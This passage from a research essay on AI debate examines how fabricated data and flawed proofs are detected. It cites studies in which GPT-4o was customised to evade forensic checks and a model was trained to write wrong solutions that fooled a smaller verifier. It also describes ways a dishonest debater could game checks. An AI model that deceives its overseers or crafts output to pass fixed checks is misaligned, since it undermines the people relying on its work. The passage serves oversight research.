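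A typical paper reported five baseline variables, which gives ten averages for two groups, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle could rarely tell whether a single value was false, but he could find patterns, such as a sequence of numbers repeated further down a column. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, the copied segments became visible only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

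Summaries sometimes contain patterns too. One trial without a spreadsheet reported 32 patient counts, all of them even. If the counts are independent and equally likely to be odd or even, this happens about once in four billion trials.

Carlisle's older test would have missed most of these cases. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had baseline averages that looked unremarkable (a p-value above 0.01). The test flagged 25 trials in all, and he found no false data in about half of them.

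These rates depend on one person's judgement. Carlisle knew where each trial came from, and he acknowledges that his expectations about some countries may have affected what he found. He also missed false data on first inspection. In one case he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. "False" in his study also includes honest mistakes. He used the word "zombies" for the 43 of the 73 trials that he judged worthless, whether through lying or incompetence.

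### Data made by language models

In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that GPT-4 could produce a medical dataset supporting a conclusion chosen in advance. Isaac Hanson reported that this took minutes. The researcher Matthias Wjst objected that making a credible dataset was much harder than the press had suggested, in a blog post titled *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*

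Wjst then joined a larger test, reported in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). The team had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic checks on them. The checks found 103 signs of fabrication, including names that did not match the patient's sex, first visits at weekends and miscalculated ages. The team then built a customised version of the model to avoid such signs. The same number of checks on 12 new datasets from this version found 14 signs, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

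The second result matters more for debate. A fabricator who knows the checks can design data to pass them, and training against an opponent that uses fixed checks would teach a debater to do the same. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of genuine data, a common threshold in statistics, genuine datasets would have produced about 15 flags, one more than the improved fakes.

*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) measured how well a detector of fake papers works on a new generator. The researchers collected 1,012 recent papers on language processing and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics, with invented tables of results. Their detector uses a language model to measure how surprising a table's digits are compared with its headings. In the fakes, conventional headings tended to come with unusual digits. The numbers were also too tidy, with more repeated values and smoother trends.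 The researchers then tested the detector on fakes by GPT-5.2, a newer model it had not been trained on.

Images are another common form of evidence. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 images of protein tests and tumours from published studies and made a version of each that reversed the result. They showed the images to 24 researchers with doctorates and at least five years' experience. The table compares these tests with Carlisle's check on baseline averages.

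| Test | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline averages, p below 0.01 | 16% | 3% |
| Table detector, same generator as in training | 93% | 5% |
| Table detector, newer generator | 22% | 5% |
| Experts looking at images | 38.5% | 38.5% |

In the first row, "fakes" are the trials in which Carlisle found false data, and the others count as genuine.

The experts did no better than chance, and the best of three commercial detectors reached an AUROC of 0.79. Luo and colleagues kept only successful forgeries, each of which took about five to ten attempts, and the detectors were not designed for scientific images. The result was similar for microscopy. In a survey reported in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, 250 scientists told real images from AI-made ones with 40–51% accuracy.

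When fakes are rare, even a 5% rate of false alarms can make most of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 papers, of which 100 are fabricated by the newer model. The table detector would catch about 22 of these and flag about 535 genuine papers, so 96% of its flags would be wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using it to choose which papers a person should examine, not as evidence of misconduct. That use suits the mass-produced output of paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, better than a debate about one study, where a flag would give the judge only a weak reason for doubt.

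Banning people from generating such data would be hard because the data has honest uses. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (Barr, Quan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether GPT-4o could produce realistic surgical records for research and teaching where privacy rules limit access to real ones.

### Hours to invent, years to refute

Fabricating research data now takes very little effort. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model’s Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master’s Thesis*, experienced researchers used ChatGPT to produce passable theses in a single work session, and a credible dataset with a few extra steps. Close inspection showed that several variables in the data had unrealistic distributions.

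Checking a spreadsheet takes longer. Carlisle spent hours on some and more than 24 hours on one. But the work is mostly computation, and AI debaters have plenty of computing power. In seconds, a program can sort a spreadsheet's rows by each column in turn and look for repeated segments. If the fabricator left a pattern, a capable opponent may find it with about as little effort as it took to make the data, and the judge can confirm it by looking at a few rows.

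If fabricated data show no suspicious pattern, someone has to repeat the measurement to check them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent eight years, ending in 2021, and about $2 million trying to repeat influential laboratory experiments. It planned 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 from 23, at an average of about $40,000 each. Those papers were not suspected of fraud, but repeating a fabricated experiment would cost about the same. A failed replication also doesn't prove fabrication, because chance or a small difference in method can change a result.

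The gap between the effort of fabricating data and the effort of detecting it also depends on what the fabricator claims to have measured. Inventing 30 years of follow-up data takes no longer than inventing 30 days of it, but repeating the study takes 30 years. Giving the honest debater more computing power can make up for a constant gap in other debates, but it doesn't shorten that wait.

Detecting false data may not keep it out of the literature. Carlisle remarks that people often discover false studies years after publication, and that retraction follows years later. In one case, *Anaesthesia* had waited more than a year for an institution to complete its investigation. About a third of the submitted trials with false data later appeared in print, most of them in other journals, so a fabricator who fails once can try again with little extra effort.

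Meanwhile, others rely on the data. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a screening of 374 trials from 18 medical reviews. The screening found that 95 of the trials were too untrustworthy to use, and removing them made an important difference to the conclusions of six reviews. A debater that cited one of those six in good faith would have defended a conclusion that rested on bad data.

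### Raising the fabricator's costs

Asking for raw data makes a fabricator invent much more. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI and how to identify it*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) found that ChatGPT could produce convincing figures for several well-known physics experiments because simple equations describe the clearest results. It could also change a narrow strip of a real dataset so that an ordinary result looked like a major discovery. But a paper typically shows five to ten datasets out of hundreds or thousands, and ChatGPT could not keep long series of measurements consistent with one another.

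The two researchers therefore recommend publishing the full record, including temperatures, timestamps and instrument settings. Their evidence concerns one consumer tool in mid-2026, which they note had improved considerably since 2023. The barrier is practical, and better software may remove it. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) gives a more general reason to check raw data against physical laws. A vast number of datasets share the same averages and correlations, but only a tiny fraction of them could have come from a real measurement.

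With the full record, a debater can search every file and show the judge two that contradict each other, but it can't show that files which agree came from an instrument. It also can't search files that nobody has released, so the rules would have to make a debater that relies on a study supply its files or give up the study as evidence. Asking for files takes little effort. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which the journal *Anaesthesia* emailed researchers to request the patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent for review, with one reminder.

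Preregistration fixes a study's plan before the data exist, so a debater can compare the plan with the published paper and quote any difference. Researchers on one project compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their plans and found an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that had been added without acknowledgement. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a favourable result after seeing the data, but it doesn't prevent fabrication, because someone who invents the data can make them fit the plan exactly.

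An instrument could protect its readings from later changes by signing each one with a secret key as it records it. A debater could check the signature in a fraction of a second, and anyone who altered the reading would have to forge a signature. But the signature doesn't prove what the instrument measured, since readings from a thermometer in the wrong beaker would still have valid signatures. Frolov and Kravchenko raise a similar problem with storing data in a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, because someone could change the data before entering it. They also expect fabricators to get round watermarks in AI output by switching to another company's model.

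Random audits give the judge information that neither debater controls. Suppose an auditor picks 30 of a trial's 1,000 patients and checks the hospital's own records for each. If the researchers invented 100 patients, the auditor has about a 96% chance of picking at least one. With ten invented patients, the chance is 26%, and with one it is 3%. As with sampling subclaims, the audit works best when a false conclusion needs many false records. Before the auditor draws the sample, the researchers must hand over the whole dataset or publish a hash of it, so that they can't correct only the records the auditor will see. Unlike Carlisle's early requests, this audit doesn't require anyone to notice something suspicious first.

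Developers could use audits in training to discourage fabrication. Suppose an invented measurement earns a debater one point if nobody checks it, and an audit always exposes it. If developers audit one debate in 20, a penalty of more than 19 points makes fabrication lose points on average. For 100,000 debates, that means 5,000 audits, or $200 million at $40,000 each. Auditing one debate in 1,000 would cost $4 million and need a penalty of more than 999 points, but the debaters would have only about 100 audits to learn from. Checking existing records is much cheaper than repeating experiments, so auditing is most practical where an independent party already holds the records.

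Lying is also harder when facts have to agree with one another. Ten datasets from one device form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 100 datasets form 4,950. An honest experimenter's datasets agree without any effort because they all come from the same device. Frolov and Kravchenko point out that each of these devices has its own pattern of peaks and shifts, so a fabricator has to make larger and larger changes as measurements accumulate. But where simple equations describe everything, a fabricator can compute data that agree.

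The most useful facts for detecting fabricated data are ones the fabricator doesn't control, such as a pharmacy's sales, another hospital's admissions or the weather on the day of a field study. If these facts are public, a debater can look them up and show the judge where they conflict with the data. If nobody recorded them, the debater can't send anyone to collect them. Agreement among them is also weak evidence if they all trace back to one source.

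## Measured rates of finding errors in proofs, code and solutions

Readers can miss mistakes in a mathematical proof for years, even though the proof contains everything they need to find them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error in 1890.

Kempe's error concerns an uncoloured region whose neighbours already use all four colours. When the region had five neighbours, Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions on one side, then swapping another pair along a chain on the other side. Each swap works by itself, but on some maps doing both gives neighbouring regions the same colour. Charles de la Vallée Poussin later published an example with 15 regions, which a reader can check in minutes.

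The error stood for eleven years, though it takes only minutes to confirm. That delay doesn't tell us how hard the error was to find, because nobody recorded how many people looked or how much effort they made. They also had little reason to look, since the theorem is true (the first correct proof came in 1976) and nothing about the conclusion suggested a mistake. In an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows from the start that there is a flaw to find.

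### How often models find errors in proofs

Flawed proofs now take very little effort to produce, because AI models write them even when trying to write correct ones. In *IMProofBench* (2025), the mathematicians who wrote the research-level questions found logical errors in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Such errors are easy to overlook. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one wrong assertion midway through a proof can leave every later step locally valid.

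Even a model's developers may miss errors in its proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company had been confident in one attempt that later turned out to be wrong.

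In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured how well models locate errors in three collections of proofs. They had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, then check the modules one at a time. For comparison, the same model read each proof whole.

In one competition solution, an early step showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {3, −5} meets the first condition but not the second. The model detected this mismatch when the lemma and the earlier result were together in one module.

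The table gives the results for the modular method.

| Proofs | Who made the errors | Searcher | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 competition solutions | AI models | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 90% | 28% fewer than when reading the proof whole |
| 100 research papers | Researchers | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 60% | Several per paper at most |
| 16 AI proofs of research problems | AI models | GPT-5.5, one run | 66% | 23% of all reports |

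Nobody planted these errors, so the writers presumably didn't know where they were. The research papers contained 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Some of the false alarms in those papers may be real errors that the authors never noticed or mentioned.

*LemmaBench* (2026) reports that a model judging proofs step by step tends to reject them for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. In a debate, a dishonest debater could exploit this by objecting to harmless steps in a correct proof.

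For the 16 research proofs, reading the whole proof once found 54% of the errors, and repeating this found almost nothing new. If each run had an independent 54% chance of catching each error, three runs would have caught 90%. The runs must have kept missing many of the same errors. That might suggest that those errors were hard to find, but human referees had found all of them. The model also found more when it read the same proofs in modules, so the way it searched probably explains some of the misses. (With only 24 errors in the collection, the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors.)

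### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that a typical result took computation equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on an earlier and smaller release, gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for finding all ten solutions.

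OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof in Lean could contain errors, and it withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, though some of the changes only clarified hypotheses or updated a citation.

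Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Nobody has published how many hours the search took, so it can't be compared with the three hours of computation. Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, which is only a minimum for the number with serious flaws. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

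Much of the work of finding errors is reading. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, reports that a senior colleague of hers couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. Nobody can tell whether the model found a real error or raised a false alarm until someone checks that manuscript.

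### What machine checking changes

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one. Checking every step exposes any flaw, so if such checks become easy, obfuscation in mathematics will lose most of its effect.

AI systems are getting much faster at writing formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. By November the company said the same work took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, or about two per paper. All were minor and fixable, but they show that a full check can find errors that have survived publication.

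Progress in formalising proofs is recent and uneven. Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the output was full of errors. Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results in OpenAI's October release came with formal proofs, while Infobae later gave 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an honest debater could submit a formal proof as a single step. A dishonest debater can't do this for a false claim, because a sound checker won't accept the proof. But a failed attempt to formalise an argument doesn't show where the flaw is, since the step where it fails may be true but difficult to formalise. If the rules don't require the side making a claim to prove it formally, the opponent may still be unable to name a false step.

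A formal proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. In September OpenAI released a paper with a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution, which would mean that Lean confirmed the result but not the argument in the paper.

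### Code and worked solutions

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., OpenAI, 2024) measured how often paid human reviewers and a model trained as a critic found bugs that contractors had inserted by hand into code written by ChatGPT. The model caught about 85% of the inserted bugs, and the reviewers caught about 25%. The contractors knew exactly where each bug was and described it as if they had just caught it in a review. In most of the work, they also had to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The critic reported more nonexistent bugs than people did, but people working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

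The same year, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* came closer to studying deliberate deception. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems that a much smaller model would accept as right. As training went on, people working under a time limit got worse at judging these solutions, but better at judging solutions from a model trained to be both correct and convincing. Training rewarded the dishonest model for wrong final answers that the small model accepted, and didn't require it to identify the false step. Most of the computation went into training, after which each new solution took only one more run of the model.

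Even so, the flaws in those solutions can't have been hard to find in the sense that matters for obfuscated arguments. A grade-school solution has a handful of steps, and a careful adult with enough time can check them all, but the time limit made it harder for the searchers to find the flaws.

Newer results on worked solutions show that the rate of finding errors depends heavily on the searcher. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave Llama3-70B, a model from 2024, solutions containing a mistake and asked it to name the first wrong step.

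| What the model received | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 18% | 10% |
| The wrong solution | 43% | 20% |
| The wrong solution and a correct one | 50% | 24% |
| The wrong solution and a corrected version of it | 61% | 33% |

Giving the model a correct solution raised its success rate by only a few points, so knowing the right answer was not enough to locate the error. It is also not enough for the two debaters facing an obfuscated argument, but the errors here were not obfuscated, since the datasets already recorded where each one was. GPT-5.4 mini's 90% on competition proofs, which are generally harder, also suggests that the older model failed more because of its own limits than because the errors were hard to find. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and scoring.

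*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested how well models find places where the Lean code for a mathematical problem differs in meaning from the original. The people who built the problem collections had made these errors by accident. The models caught most of them, but raised so many false alarms that experts had to sort through the results. The models were much more reliable when the difference was explicit, as with a mismatched definition, than when they had to work out whether the code preserved the intended meaning.

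### Errors that nobody has found

Researchers can score a search for an error only if they know where the error is, so someone must have already found it or put it there. This limits what they can learn about obfuscation from detection rates. The 100 research papers were included in the collection because their authors had announced a correction. A paper with an error that nobody had been able to locate would not have qualified.

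Barkallah and colleagues filtered their collection of AI research proofs further. They started with 39 solutions, removed all those by one system that made many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it would tend to remove proofs with flaws hard enough to divide expert referees.

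Inserted bugs have a different limitation, which is that the contractor knows where the bug is and only has to hide it from the reviewer. The builder of an obfuscated argument must be unable to find the flaw too. High detection rates on inserted bugs therefore don't show that obfuscated arguments are easy to refute, and since a stronger reader might immediately find the bugs that reviewers missed, low rates don't show that such arguments are common.

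*FaithSieve* (2026) evaluates proof checking with two measures. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that a reader correctly classes as valid or invalid. Exact accuracy also requires the reader to name the first wrong step in each invalid proof. A capable reader should have high binary accuracy but low exact accuracy on obfuscated arguments. A weak reader may show the same pattern on ordinary errors, so an experiment has to rule out weak reading as the cause.

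### Separating weak searchers from hard flaws

Such an experiment would pair equally able players, either experts or copies of one model. One player, the builder, gets a question and a wrong answer, writes the most convincing argument it can for that answer, and records the time spent. The other, the searcher, is told that the answer is wrong and tries to name a false step in the argument. Searchers get as much time as the builder took, then four times as much, then 16 times as much.

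The experimenters need to know where the flaw is without relying on anyone's search. They could choose questions whose subclaims they can settle using means the players lack, such as a detailed physics simulation they have already run. The builder would also bet on which step is false before the search begins. If its bets do no better than chance over many arguments, the builder doesn't know where the flaws are.

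Two comparisons would then separate the explanations.

- The same searchers also look for planted errors in arguments of similar length, where other experts have already shown that a reader can find the error. This measures how good the searchers are.
- A second group of searchers reads both correct and flawed arguments without learning which answers are wrong. This gives a false-alarm rate and shows how often readers can tell that an argument is flawed at all.

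If searchers find 40% of both the planted errors and the builders' flaws, the searchers are probably weak and the experiment needs better ones. If they find 95% of the planted errors but only 10% of the builders' flaws, even with 16 times the builder's time, the flaws are hard for searchers of that ability to find. If they find about 95% of both, building a false argument that resists refutation takes more effort or skill than the builders had.

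Varying the builder's time would show how search time grows with building time, which the physics debates of 2020 did not measure. Suppose builders spend one, two and four hours. If searchers typically need three, six and 12 hours to find the error, search always takes three times as long as building, and the debate rules can make up for the difference. If they need three, 12 and 48 hours, search time grows with the square of building time, as with Merkle's puzzles.

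In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes and Pfau discussed how to design such studies. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer very reliably. She pointed out that the usual standard, beating some baseline by a statistically significant margin, requires many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. According to a reply in the same discussion, the studies since 2020 had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments.

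A rough calculation supports Barnes. An experiment needs about 1,500 debates in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 60% to 65%. If a method is meant to be almost always right, 30 debates are informative, because a method that is right only 90% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through all 30 without a mistake. With the same budget, researchers could therefore spend about 100 times as long on each debate. Deep trees with undecided subclaims may appear only in debates of that length.

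Pfau was interested in how often honest debaters can find a stable argument, which an experiment on search costs would not measure. He suggested questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural instead of finding a mathematical error. He noted that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like for such questions.

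He expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable problems to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. He would therefore count debate as useful only if training with it makes this transfer more reliable at an acceptable cost. An experiment with models would also have to give debate training to the ones that build the false arguments. An untrained model asked to defend a wrong answer may write a careless argument, as Guan and Hou's small models did with their subclaims, and refuting it quickly would be poor evidence of what a trained debater could build.
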